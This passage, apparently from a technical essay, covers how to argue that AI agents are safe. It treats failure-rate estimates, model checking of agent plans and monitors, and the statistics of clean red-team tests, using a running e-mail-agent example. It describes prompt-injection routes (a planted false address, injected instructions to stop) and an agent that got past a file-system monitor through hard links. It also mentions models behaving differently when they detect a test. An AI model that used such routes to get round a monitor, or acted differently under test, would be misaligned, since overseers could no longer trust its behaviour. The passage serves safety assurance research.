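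The reasoning takes two steps. If a type of leak occurs with probability p in each session, the probability that it occurs exactly once in n sessions is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives the average value of the estimate:

E[s/n] = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side is also the probability that a session shows a type that all n − 1 previous sessions missed. On average, s/n is therefore exactly right for a search of n − 1 sessions and very slightly too high for the full search of n sessions.

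Böhme applied the estimate to fuzzing, a way of testing software in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to try to cause a crash. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) describes Böhme as treating bugs like species in an ecological survey. The estimate indicates how likely the fuzzer is to have missed something, which helps testers decide when to stop.

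Suppose that testers run 400 sessions on version 1 of the e-mail agent, and 48 of them end in a leak. Of the ten types of leak, four occur 20, 12, 6 and 4 times, and the other six occur once each. The estimated chance that the next session will reveal a new type is therefore 6/400, or 1.5%. A second team also sees 48 leaks in 400 sessions, but of only four types, each occurring at least five times. The second team's estimate is zero, although the leak rate is 12% in both cases.

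Failures can remain even when the estimate is zero. If a leak occurs once in 10,000 sessions, a search of 400 sessions would miss it about 96% of the time. The estimate measures the total probability of all undiscovered types, not how many there are or how much harm they could do.

It also depends on several assumptions:

- The sessions are independent. Red-teamers usually build on whatever worked last time, which breaks this assumption. Statisticians have developed separate methods for some kinds of dependent data.
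- The system and the way of choosing sessions stay the same throughout. A repair halfway through the search changes the system.
- The testers notice every leak and sort leaks into types consistently. If they count five wordings of the false accountant's request as five types, they may add five to s.
- The sessions resemble those that the safety claim is about. A fuzzer's estimate describes what the fuzzer would find next. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas propose using reports from trial users instead, so that the result describes what the next user would meet.

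Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call s/n a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. They simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of the samples. After 100 reports, that share rose to 89%. A safety case based on a small number of sessions should therefore give a margin of error as well as the estimate.

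Recent uses of the method on language models concern their training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies it to facts that appear only once in that data and extends it to models that can answer "I don't know". *Forking* (2026) uses it to predict how often a familiar stretch of text will continue in a way not found in the training data. The predictions followed the overall pattern closely but were too low, which would be dangerous in a safety case. Neither paper tests the method on failures of AI agents.

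Repairs make the estimate harder to use. If the developers of the e-mail agent repair all ten types of leak that the first team found, the estimate stays at 1.5%, because it covers only the types that nobody found. The true figure for version 2 may be higher. Suppose the leak to a late recipient was the one that ended 20 of the 400 sessions. In version 2 those sessions would continue and might run into failures that the leak had hidden.

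Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that hidden failures of this kind can affect no more users than the defect that hides them. That argument is sufficient for a program released with the defect still in place. Once the developers have repaired it, however, the hidden failures could affect up to the 5% of sessions that the defect used to end, which is more than three times the original estimate of 1.5%. The developers therefore cannot apply that estimate to version 2, and need to run new sessions and count again.

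## The view that exhaustive checking can show the absence of failure

Testing samples an agent's behaviour, whereas a formal verification tool can examine every run that a formal model allows. If it finds no failure, this proves that the formal model has none, which an ordinary null result cannot do. Whether the proof extends to the deployment depends on other claims, which the tool cannot check.

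### How a model checker searches

Model checking needs a formal model K and a specification φ. K consists of states, which are snapshots of the system, and transitions, which are the steps from one state to another. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Counterexample Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2021) explain that either K satisfies φ, written K ⊨ φ, or the tool returns a counterexample trace.

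A very small formal model of version 1 of the e-mail agent is enough to show the search. Each state records the answers to four yes-or-no questions: whether the agent has attached a private file, whether the guard has passed the draft, whether the user has approved every recipient, and whether the message has gone out. That makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. At the start, the draft has one recipient, an approved colleague, and nothing else has happened. The agent can then take four actions, in any order, until the message goes out:

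- attach the private file;
- ask for a check, in which the guard passes the draft if the user has approved every recipient;
- add an unapproved recipient;
- send the message, which works only if the guard has passed the draft.

The specification is still □((send ∧ private) → trusted). The tool begins at the starting state, finds every state one step away, then every new state one step beyond those, and tests each against the specification.

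| Steps from the start | New states | Breach of the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 3 | None |
| 2 | 4 | None |
| 3 | 3 | None |
| 4 | 1 | A private file has gone to an unapproved recipient |

The tool prints a path to the breach: attach, check, add, send. This is the late-recipient leak.

In version 2 the guard checks at the moment of sending, so three questions are enough to describe a state. The search finds six reachable states and ends because no action leads to a new one. None of the six breaches the specification. The agent could edit the draft indefinitely without leaving these states, so the result covers runs of every length, which no number of test sessions could do.

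Formal models of real systems are much larger. Every extra yes-or-no question doubles the number of combinations, so thirty questions give more than a billion. To handle this, some tools, such as the model checker nuXmv, represent large sets of states as logical formulas instead of listing them one by one.

A trace from a large formal model can be hard to use. Kaleeswaran and colleagues, who reviewed 116 publications on explaining counterexamples, call a counterexample only the symptom of a fault. It is often long, includes states and variables unrelated to the error, and does not point to the cause. Even the four-step trace above shows only that a late recipient gets the file. An engineer still has to work out that the guard checks too early.

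### Checking an agent's plan before it acts

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies model checking to the plans of AI agents. The tool extends CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection. In CaMeL, one AI model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which cannot use tools, reads untrusted material and returns only data, such as a name or an address. CaMeL checks each tool call while the program runs. CaMeLoT also checks the whole program before any tool runs.

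Their worked example concerns a message to someone called Bob:

1. The planning model writes a three-line program. It reads the messages in a channel, has the other AI model extract Bob's e-mail address from them, and sends Bob the text "Meeting at 3pm".
2. CaMeLoT turns the program into a machine with five states: a start, one state for each line, and an end. It labels them with the tools called so far and the source of each value. Bob's address came from untrusted messages, so it counts as tainted.
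3. The rule is AG(call_send_direct_message → recipient_trusted). AG means "on every path, at every step", so the agent may never call the message tool with an untrusted recipient.
4. nuXmv searches the states and reports that the rule is false. Its trace ends in a state where the program calls the message tool and the recipient is tainted.
5. CaMeLoT turns the trace into a repair prompt, which contains the broken rule, a simplified description of the path and general instructions for repair. The planning model writes a new program, and the cycle repeats until a program passes or the permitted number of repairs runs out.

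No message has gone out by this point. If an attacker had posted a false address for Bob in the channel, the original program would have sent the message to the attacker. The rule would accept an address that the planning model wrote into the program, for example because the user's request contained it.

The e-mail agent's requirement only partly fits this scheme. In CaMeLoT, "trusted" describes where an address came from, so a trusted address may still belong to someone the user never approved. CaMeLoT also leaves it to CaMeL's checks during the run to separate public from private data, because it may be unknown at the planning stage who can read a given file. CaMeLoT could require a trusted recipient for every message, but that would also block harmless replies.

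Nikolaou and colleagues tried to restate 28 of CaMeL's policies as rules that a tool can check in advance, and fully succeeded with 22. They then compared CaMeL with CaMeLoT on 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. In 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under either system. In the other 75, the systems gave the same verdict on 59 plans, CaMeLoT alone passed nine, and CaMeL alone passed seven. The tasks contained no prompt injections, so the comparison does not measure resistance to attack.

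CaMeLoT did better on tests with plans written by hand. It caught all seven unsafe versions of a plan for handling security alerts, such as one that opened an incident ticket and never closed it. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL was not built to express. In another 20 cases, CaMeLoT blocked every bad plan and passed every good one. These perfect scores are unsurprising, because a model checker should catch any breach of a correctly written rule. The result of 22 policies out of 28 is more informative, because it shows how much of an existing set of rules a tool can settle before the agent acts.

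### Four subgoals behind a clean result

Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2024), in *PLACIDUS*, give a GSN pattern for evidence of this kind. The top goal is a claim about the system, the strategy is to argue from model checking, and four subgoals support it. For version 2 of the e-mail agent they would be:

| Subgoal | What it means here | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The formal model represents the system | The mailbox allows no relevant action that the formal model leaves out, and the guard works as described | Comparison with the code; runs in a real mailbox |
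| The specification captures the requirement | The formula rules out every message that the user would regard as a leak | Review by people who understand the requirement |
| Checking found no violation | All six reachable states satisfy the formula | The tool's output |
| The method is sound | If the tool reports no violation, the formal model contains none | A proof about the method; a check with another tool |

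The tool's output supports only one of the four subgoals. In the published example, the subgoal about representing the system has no evidence beneath it. A later version, in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025), has three subgoals. The tool's output supports one, and expert opinion supports the others. The top goal of this version concerns the formal model instead of the system, so the diagram no longer includes the question of whether the model represents the system. Anyone using this version in a safety case would have to raise that question elsewhere.

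A counterexample trace refutes the subgoal that checking found no violation. The engineers then replay the trace in the real mailbox to see whether it also refutes the top goal. If the mail program blocks the late recipient, the error is in the formal model, so the engineers add the lock on recipients to the model and run the check again.

The other three subgoals need evidence of their own because searching a formal model more thoroughly does not make it more like the system. *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World* (Goodenough and Weinstock, 2015) illustrates this with a triangle. If two sides measure 3 and 4 and meet at a right angle, then by Pythagoras's theorem the third side is exactly 5. The claim is that the third side of a real triangle is within 0.02 of 5, with 99% confidence. But the two known sides are measured only to within 0.02, and the angle to within one degree. With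 those tolerances, confidence in the claim drops to 66%, although the theorem is beyond doubt. For 99% confidence, the claim would have to allow an error of 0.05.

Goodenough and Weinstock treat formal proof like other evidence in eliminative argumentation, by listing the reasons to doubt it. The proof may contain a bug, the theorem may not express the intended property, or the formal model may not be credible. One of their examples is an engine that only an authenticated user may start. Part of the evidence that its formal model is credible is that a tool derived it from the actual code, and that engineers had already revised earlier versions in which they could not prove the property.

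Some of this evidence will always rest on human judgement. In *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM*, Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020) build tools for putting machine-checked proofs into assurance cases, a class that includes safety cases. But they hold that nobody can fully formalise an assurance case, because people have to validate formal models informally.

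### Traces that the real system cannot follow

A counterexample trace is spurious if it is possible in the formal model but not in the real system. The usual cause is abstraction, which leaves detail out of the model to keep the search manageable. For example, CaMeLoT ignores the conditions in a program and treats both branches as possible. Suppose a plan extracts an address from a message and sends a message there only if the address matches an entry in the user's contacts. CaMeLoT would still find that a tainted address can reach the message tool, and would reject a plan that may be safe. Nikolaou and colleagues accept such false alarms because they usually lead only to one more round of repair.

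Replaying a trace on the real system is the way to find out whether the failure also happens there. König, Heinzemann and colleagues did this in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* for software that Bosch and Cariad developed to decide when a self-driving car should change lanes. Their tools translated more than 1,000 lines of the code into a formal model, added a formal description of motorway traffic, and used the model checker nuXmv to check that the car never hits a vehicle in front.

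nuXmv found a crash in seven steps. The software kept track of only the nearest vehicle ahead. That vehicle moved out of the lane and sped up while another one beyond it braked hard, and the self-driving car accelerated into the gap. In another trace, the car and a vehicle from two lanes away merged into the same space. The researchers replayed both traces in simulation with the full driving software, and both crashes happened there too. These were real faults in the software, though the replay still used simulated roads and sensors.

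A clean result cannot be tested in the same way, because it leaves no trace to replay. Checking can also miss a failure if the formal model leaves out something the real system can do. König and colleagues therefore tried to make their model too pessimistic, with other drivers behaving worse than they normally would. Checking a model that allows everything the real system can do, and more, may produce false alarms but will not miss a failure.

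A formal model is often harsher than reality in some ways and easier in others. This one had harsher traffic than most roads, but its sensors were perfect and other vehicles chose a new acceleration only once a second. After the researchers repaired the two faults in a simplified version of the software, nuXmv proved that no crash of this kind could occur. They say it is unclear what such a proof means for the real system.

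The small formal model of the e-mail agent also combines pessimistic and optimistic assumptions. The agent may take the four actions in any order, including orders that no sensible assistant would choose, which is a pessimistic assumption about the AI model. The optimistic assumption is about the mailbox, which has no calendar invitations in the formal model, so the search would never find a leak through one.

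### Clean results that prove little

A specification can hold vacuously, that is, only because the situation it describes never arises. The e-mail formula restricts only messages that contain private data. If the engineer left file attachment out of the formal model, no message in the model would ever contain private data, and the tool would correctly report that the specification holds. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a similar problem with plans. An injected instruction may tell the agent to stop or to avoid all tools, and the resulting plan satisfies every security policy while doing nothing for the user.

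The remedy is to check that the situation can arise. In the logic that CaMeLoT uses, EF means "on some path, eventually", so the engineer would also check

EF(send ∧ private)

This holds for version 2 because in one of its six reachable states, a message has gone to the approved colleague with the private file attached. Goodenough and Weinstock likewise count reachable states and provable simple properties in a formal model's favour, provided that every state is reachable. A safety case should include these results next to the main one, since they take little work to produce and a reviewer cannot infer them from "no violation found".

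A bounded search, which examines runs only up to a certain length, can also mislead. In the e-mail example, a search limited to three steps would have found nothing wrong with version 1, because its leak takes four. König and colleagues note that bounded checking with nuXmv can disprove a specification but never prove one. They used it because it is fast. With ten other vehicles on the road, it took about 20 minutes to find a crash. An unbounded search with four other vehicles took 5.7 days in the only run they list as finished, and earlier runs had often continued for days or weeks without an answer. A report that gives a clean result without saying whether the search was bounded omits the most important fact about that result.

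The number of traces doesn't indicate the number of faults either. König and colleagues found that nuXmv returns essentially the same counterexample until someone repairs the fault. To get their two traces from a single version of the software, they had to forbid the car to change lanes in one of the searches. The Good-Turing estimate, which is based on how often testers see each type of failure, is therefore not useful here.

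Finally, the checking software may be wrong. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, examined Copilot, a NASA tool unrelated to the AI assistants of the same name. Engineers describe a monitor, a small program that watches a system for dangerous conditions, and Copilot translates the description into C code. The researchers built a separate tool to prove that the code matches the description. When they tried it on Copilot's own test examples, they found memory errors, incorrect code, and a function that returned 1 for an input of 0 when it should have returned 0. Copilot's developers have since fixed these bugs.

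Scott and colleagues separate this problem from the question of whether the monitor enforces the right property. The e-mail agent's developers would need evidence on both points for the guard. Even a proof that the guard's code matches its description would not have helped version 1 if the description specified checking before the last edit.

### Verifying the plan, the policy or the gate

The pattern assumes that someone can write a formal model of the whole system, and nobody can do this usefully for a large language model. Some tools can prove facts about a neural network's outputs for inputs close to a chosen one, but that is a much narrower result. König and colleagues say that their tools could in principle process code for a deep neural network, but that this is infeasible at present.

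An agent's work is also hard to check exhaustively because it can be long and unpredictable. The survey by Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic programming task may involve hundreds. Most agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete plan to check beforehand.

Developers therefore verify something simpler than the AI model. CaMeLoT can verify the plan because CaMeL makes the AI model commit to a program in advance. Where a company has fixed the order of an agent's steps, a tool can check that workflow before anyone uses it. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of 18 such workflows in which 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule about human approval. The checks took less than a second, even for workflows with thousands of steps.

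A gate is ordinary software that every action must pass through, like the e-mail agent's guard. The gate's formal model can assume that the AI model may attempt any action. A proof about the gate then holds for any AI model behind it, including one that an attacker has manipulated, and the developers can replace the AI model without repeating the proof. This is the best argument for formal evidence about AI agents. It requires that no action can bypass the gate and that the specification mentions only things the gate can observe. A proof that the gate blocks every forbidden action also does not show that the agent can still complete its tasks, which was the difficulty in the customer-service experiment.

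In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) verify a policy, the set of rules that a gate enforces. Tether is a monitor for agents that type commands into a terminal. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records what the command does, and translates the record into abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". The command's changes take effect only if the policy allows these actions.

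In their example, an agent is allowed to upload a status report but not the company's inventory. It uploads the report, copies the inventory into the report file, and tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because it marked the report as sensitive when the agent copied the inventory into it.

The policy in Sistla and colleagues' experiments has 24 rules, enough for a gap to go unnoticed. The researchers describe a bad state, such as one in which secret data has reached the agent, and ask whether any sequence of permitted actions, however long, leads to it. An AI model tries to write a proof that none does, or to find a counterexample trace within a search budget. The result is then checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. A faulty proof would fail this check, so the AI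 model does not have to be reliable. The researchers obtained proofs of seven properties in this way.

The budget may also run out with neither a proof nor a counterexample. An attempted proof can fail because the AI model was not good enough at finding proofs, a possibility the paper's description omits when it goes directly from a failed proof to the existence of a counterexample. If neither is found, a safety case should record the property as an open doubt.

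Proofs about the policy concern abstract actions, so they apply to real commands only if Tether translates those commands correctly. Sistla and colleagues call this condition the "semantic contract". It is the subgoal about representing the system in another form, and they support it with tests. One program generates sequences of file operations with a known correct translation, carries them out through randomly chosen commands, and compares the results. The researchers also told an AI agent to get past the monitor. The agent exposed gaps such as the handling of hard links, which give one file several names. After repairs, its success rate on ten tasks fell from 40% to 0% over three versions. The claim that the proofs hold for the real monitor therefore rests partly on red teaming that found no failures in the last version.

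Sistla and colleagues also tried Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks. It blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. But they included only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action, which excluded runs with background processes or database queries. They also excluded attacks that look like legitimate work, such as a harmful change to a file the agent may edit. By their count, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require someone or something to judge the content. They had adjusted the policy after trying it on benchmark runs, so it may do worse on new tasks.

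### Whether the specification captures the requirement

All these methods depend on a correct specification, and developers increasingly ask AI models to write one from a description in ordinary language. Dantas and colleagues report results from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating planning tasks into a formal planning language. GPT-4o's output followed the language's rules 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Dantas and colleagues warn of false assurance, because a model checker with the wrong specification can find no fault in an unsafe plan.

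The percentages are weak evidence about current practice. They come from one benchmark, and the survey gives them its lowest rating for certainty. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's models are far more capable. The task was also to describe planning problems, not to state safety requirements. The gap between form and meaning will probably persist, however. A program can check a formula's grammar automatically, but checking its meaning on the benchmark required a correct answer for comparison, which a developer with a new requirement does not have.

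CaMeLoT reduces the problem by restricting what the AI model may write. The model chooses from a short list of templates, such as "b is allowed only after a", and ordinary software turns the choice into a formula. When Nikolaou and colleagues had AI models write formulas directly, only 182 of the 655 from GPT-4.1 nano were usable, compared with 493 of 494 from Claude Haiku 4.5. With the templates, every formula was usable but could still be wrong. Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the right set of required actions for 85 of 97 requests when using them.

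Experts make such mistakes too. The developers of Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure area, wrote a formal specification and proved security properties against it. More than a decade later, Foster and colleagues rebuilt the specification in a modern proof tool and found that it lacked a few conditions they needed to complete their own proofs.

Recorded failures can help catch these errors, because people have already agreed that they are failures. In the red-team session with the false accountant, the tax return went to an address that the agent had added to the approved list. An engineer might well have defined "trusted" as "on the approved list", since the guard checks that list. A model checker would then pass the run, because it satisfies the specification. The transcript shows that "trusted" has to mean that the user approved the address, and that the formal model must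 include the agent's ability to change the list.

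## The view that an unsuccessful search for failures has measurable weight

No tool can check every run of an agent built on a large language model, so developers rely mostly on tests that found no failures. Some people calculate how much evidence of safety such a null result provides, while others treat it as proof or as worthless. It can be strong evidence or almost none, depending mainly on how rare the failure is and how likely the tests were to expose it.

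### What 520 clean prompts show

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the result of one trial has no influence on the others. The system gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If an AI model fails on one such prompt in a thousand, its chance of answering all 520 without a harmful output is 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 59%. Yet the same model would produce about a thousand harmful outputs in a million such requests.

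The formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Testers look for the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 520 prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.57%, or one failure in 174. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np) for small p, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. Here it gives 0.58%, slightly above the exact figure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of more than 30 operations.

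Safety cases often need several such bounds, and adding them up exaggerates the risk, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose the e-mail agent could leak by ten routes, and testers try each route 520 times without a leak. The ten bounds of 0.57% add up to 5.7%, but if the ten leak rates totalled 5.7%, the chance of seeing no leaks on any route would be about one in ten trillion. That chance is roughly e^(−520 × the total rate), so the 95% bound on the total is only about 0.58%.

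### How far a clean result should move a reviewer

A reviewer who has to choose between two descriptions of a system can use the likelihood ratio. Suppose an unsafe system fails at rate p and an acceptable one at half that rate. The likelihood ratio of n clean trials is

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts and a p of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77. A reviewer who initially thought the system was equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable would now put the chance that it is unsafe at 44%, only slightly below the initial 50%. If p is 1%, the ratio is 0.07 and the chance falls to 7%. The clean result is much stronger evidence against the more common failure because testers would have expected to see about five instances of it.

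Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns this into a limit on testing called the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which any one result could shift the odds within a given budget. For a fixed set of prompts, the most reassuring result is a clean run of the largest size the budget allows. In Kaur's example, if the unsafe system fails once in 100,000 trials, a clean run of 100,000 trials shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.65. Rescoring or regrouping the same results cannot raise the ceiling.

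Let τ be the likelihood ratio that a reviewer requires, and let r be the acceptable failure rate divided by the unsafe one. The number of clean trials needed is then

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

Kaur's two theorems follow from setting n to the largest affordable number, N. The boundary is at

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

A practical number of clean trials will meet the reviewer's requirement for failures above a certain frequency, but not for rarer ones. With 100,000 trials, an r of one half and a requirement only to halve the odds, that frequency is about 1.4 failures in 100,000 trials.

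The table gives the number of clean trials needed for claims of different strength, with r again at one half.

| What the clean result has to do | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Be less than 5% likely if the failure rate is p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
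| Shift the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench is large enough for the first three claims at a failure rate of 1%, but for none of them at 0.1%. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A test of any size can give an upper bound, so a developer worried about a one-in-10,000 failure can still report "at most one in 174", which is more informative than "no harmful outputs". Comparing two AI models takes more data. In Kaur's simulation, a test with 520 prompts had only a 23% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.5% of the time.

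The required ratio is τ = 1/(L × O), where L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay unnecessarily, and O is the reviewer's odds that the system is unsafe before seeing the test. A regulator who sets L at 100 and starts from even odds needs a factor of 100, which means 9,204 clean trials at a failure rate of 0.1%. The same regulator needs only 4,813 if they start from a one-in-ten chance that the system is unsafe. The starting odds matter this much in every such calculation, so the safety case should state them. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" about them instead of using a cautious upper bound, which can mislead people who rely on it in later decisions.

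The figure of 100,000 trials is an assumption about cost, and a developer who can pay for a million independent trials lowers the boundary to 1.4 in a million. Kaur also concedes that the theorems would lose their force if someone found a search whose required size grew more slowly than 1/p. Researchers are working on more efficient searches. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly shifts sampling towards partial answers that look likely to end in the rare failure. *SCARCE* (2026) approaches the failure in stages and gives a valid upper or lower bound even if testers decide along the way when to stop. A method ten times as efficient as plain sampling would lower Kaur's boundary by a factor of ten but not remove it.

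### One failure compared with none

Kaur's most surprising result is that a run with no failures can be stronger evidence than a run with one. The table compares the two for 520 prompts, again with the acceptable failure rate set at half the unsafe rate.

| Unsafe failure rate | Failures expected if unsafe / acceptable | A clean run shifts the odds by | One failure shifts the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
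| 1% | 5.2 / 2.6 | 13.7 towards safe | 6.8 towards safe |
| 0.5% | 2.6 / 1.3 | 3.7 towards safe | 1.8 towards safe |
| 0.1% | 0.52 / 0.26 | 1.3 towards safe | 1.5 towards unsafe |
| 0.01% | 0.052 / 0.026 | 1.03 towards safe | 1.9 towards unsafe |

The two results have equal weight when the unsafe rate is about ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), which is 0.13% here. Above that rate, the clean run has more weight. Kaur's summary that a clean run outweighs a single failure is easy to misread. Above about 0.27%, both results favour the acceptable system, because one failure is fewer than expected from the unsafe system. A clean run with 520 prompts therefore does not cancel out a failure someone else found.

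The comparison also applies only to claims about rates, because one confirmed leak still refutes the claim that the e-mail agent never leaks. But finding an input that causes a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out.

### Skilled testers and the right unit

Skilled testers can get far more out of each trial than a fixed list of prompts can. To cover them, Kaur replaces the two failure rates with two success rates for the testers. Let q₁ be the probability that one trial produces a failure if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the same probability if the system is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of n clean trials is then

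[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Kaur compares two hypothetical red teams, using illustrative numbers. The first breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign in which it finds nothing is nine times as likely if the system is acceptable as if it is unsafe, so it shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to do the same for a failure rate of one in a thousand. The second, cruder team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, and five of its clean campaigns shift the odds by a factor of only 7.6. The paper's caption puts the difference in evidence between the two kinds of campaign at "two orders of magnitude", but on its logarithmic scale the difference is about fivefold per campaign.

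Red teams usually publish an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. Two teams could both report 90% against an unsafe system, so this rate cannot show which team's failure to break a system is informative. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates may not measure the same thing. One study may give each attack a single try, while another counts a success if any of a hundred tries works. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try would score 1% in the first study and about 63% in the second. They compare this to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. They want testers to define what counts as a successful attack, the range of harmful goals and the conditions under which the attackers work.

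When a skilled team does the testing, the whole campaign counts as one trial. A tester who sends the e-mail agent a hundred messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial. To run another, the team must start again with a different tester or random seed and carry nothing over. Kaur thinks developers are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting each message as a separate trial.

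The unit also matters when a model is in use, since an attacker or a misbehaving agent may try many times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2024 test of whether two Gemini models could carry out a dangerous four-step task. The testers had run each model ten times from the start of each step, and neither model had completed any step. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used these results to work out how many attempts at single steps a model could make in use before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

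The answer is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, and 10 if the model keeps the steps it has completed. With a chance p of completing each step and B attempts, the risk is roughly Bp⁴ in the first case, where the model needs four successes in a row, and (Bp)⁴/24 in the second, where any four successes are enough. Both answers assume that the model would do no better at any step in use than it did from the testers' prepared starting points, and the test cannot establish this.

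### Measuring whether the testers would have found a leak

Since q₁ depends on the testers as well as the system, it has to be measured with a positive control, meaning a system known to have the problem. The developers of the e-mail agent could ask several teams to attack version 1, whose late-recipient leak is confirmed, without telling the teams about the leak. Kaur says AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference systems but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

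Suppose 18 of 20 campaigns break version 1. The estimate of q₁ is then 90%, with a 95% lower confidence bound of 72%. If q₀ is 10%, one clean campaign against version 2 shifts the odds by a factor of nine using the estimate, but only about three using the lower bound.

An unknown leak in version 2 may also be harder to find than the known one in version 1. A set of planted leaks, some of them deliberately obscure, would be a better control. Kaur notes another reason q₁ may be too high: the system under test may behave differently if it detects the test.

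The other rate, q₀, depends on what the claim means by "acceptable". If it means that the agent never leaks, q₀ is the rate of false alarms, because there are no real leaks to find. If it means that leaks are rare enough to tolerate, testers may find one even in an acceptable system, and q₀ is much harder to estimate. Kaur suggests using the highest plausible value, which gives the clean result the least weight.

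### Related prompts and early stopping

The formulas assume independent trials, but authors of test sets often write a few templates and vary the wording. An AI model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so ten versions provide less evidence than ten unrelated prompts. The usual correction divides n by the design effect

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If AdvBench consisted of 52 families of ten prompts with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the 520 prompts would count as about 274. The upper bound would rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%.

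Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial calculation, which lets the failure rate vary between families. In this example, that calculation gives a bound of about 0.82%, so the simple correction moves the bound in the right direction but too far.

Kaur's real example is the report that Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model in 2023. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and for four prompts they found a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The report does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Users receive individual responses, but readers can calculate a failure rate only per prompt.

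Testers also tend to watch the results come in and stop when they look good, which can make a bound designed for a fixed number of trials too low. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this for the quantity that the Good-Turing estimate measures, the chance that the next session shows a new type of failure. Their method works like a series of bets. In its simplest form:

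1. The testers start with one unit of imaginary money and bet that the chance of a new type is below some limit u, such as 10%.
2. A session with nothing new multiplies the money by 1 + u. A session with a new type multiplies it by u.
3. While the true chance is u or more, the money does not grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 units during that time is at most 5%.
4. If the money does reach 20, the testers may stop and claim with 95% confidence that the chance is below u.

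For a limit of 10%, this takes 32 sessions in a row without a new type. A test whose length the testers fix in advance takes 29, so being free to stop at any time adds only three sessions. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, because early sessions usually turn up many new types. Li and colleagues tried it on records of real work by coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. Getting the bound below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. When they relied partly on a cheaper, fallible judge, they needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions.

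### Older limits from aviation

Reliability engineers reached similar conclusions about ordinary software in the early 1990s. Requirements for aircraft called for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what failure-free running could contribute to such a claim. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a program runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

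t₀ / (t₀ + t)

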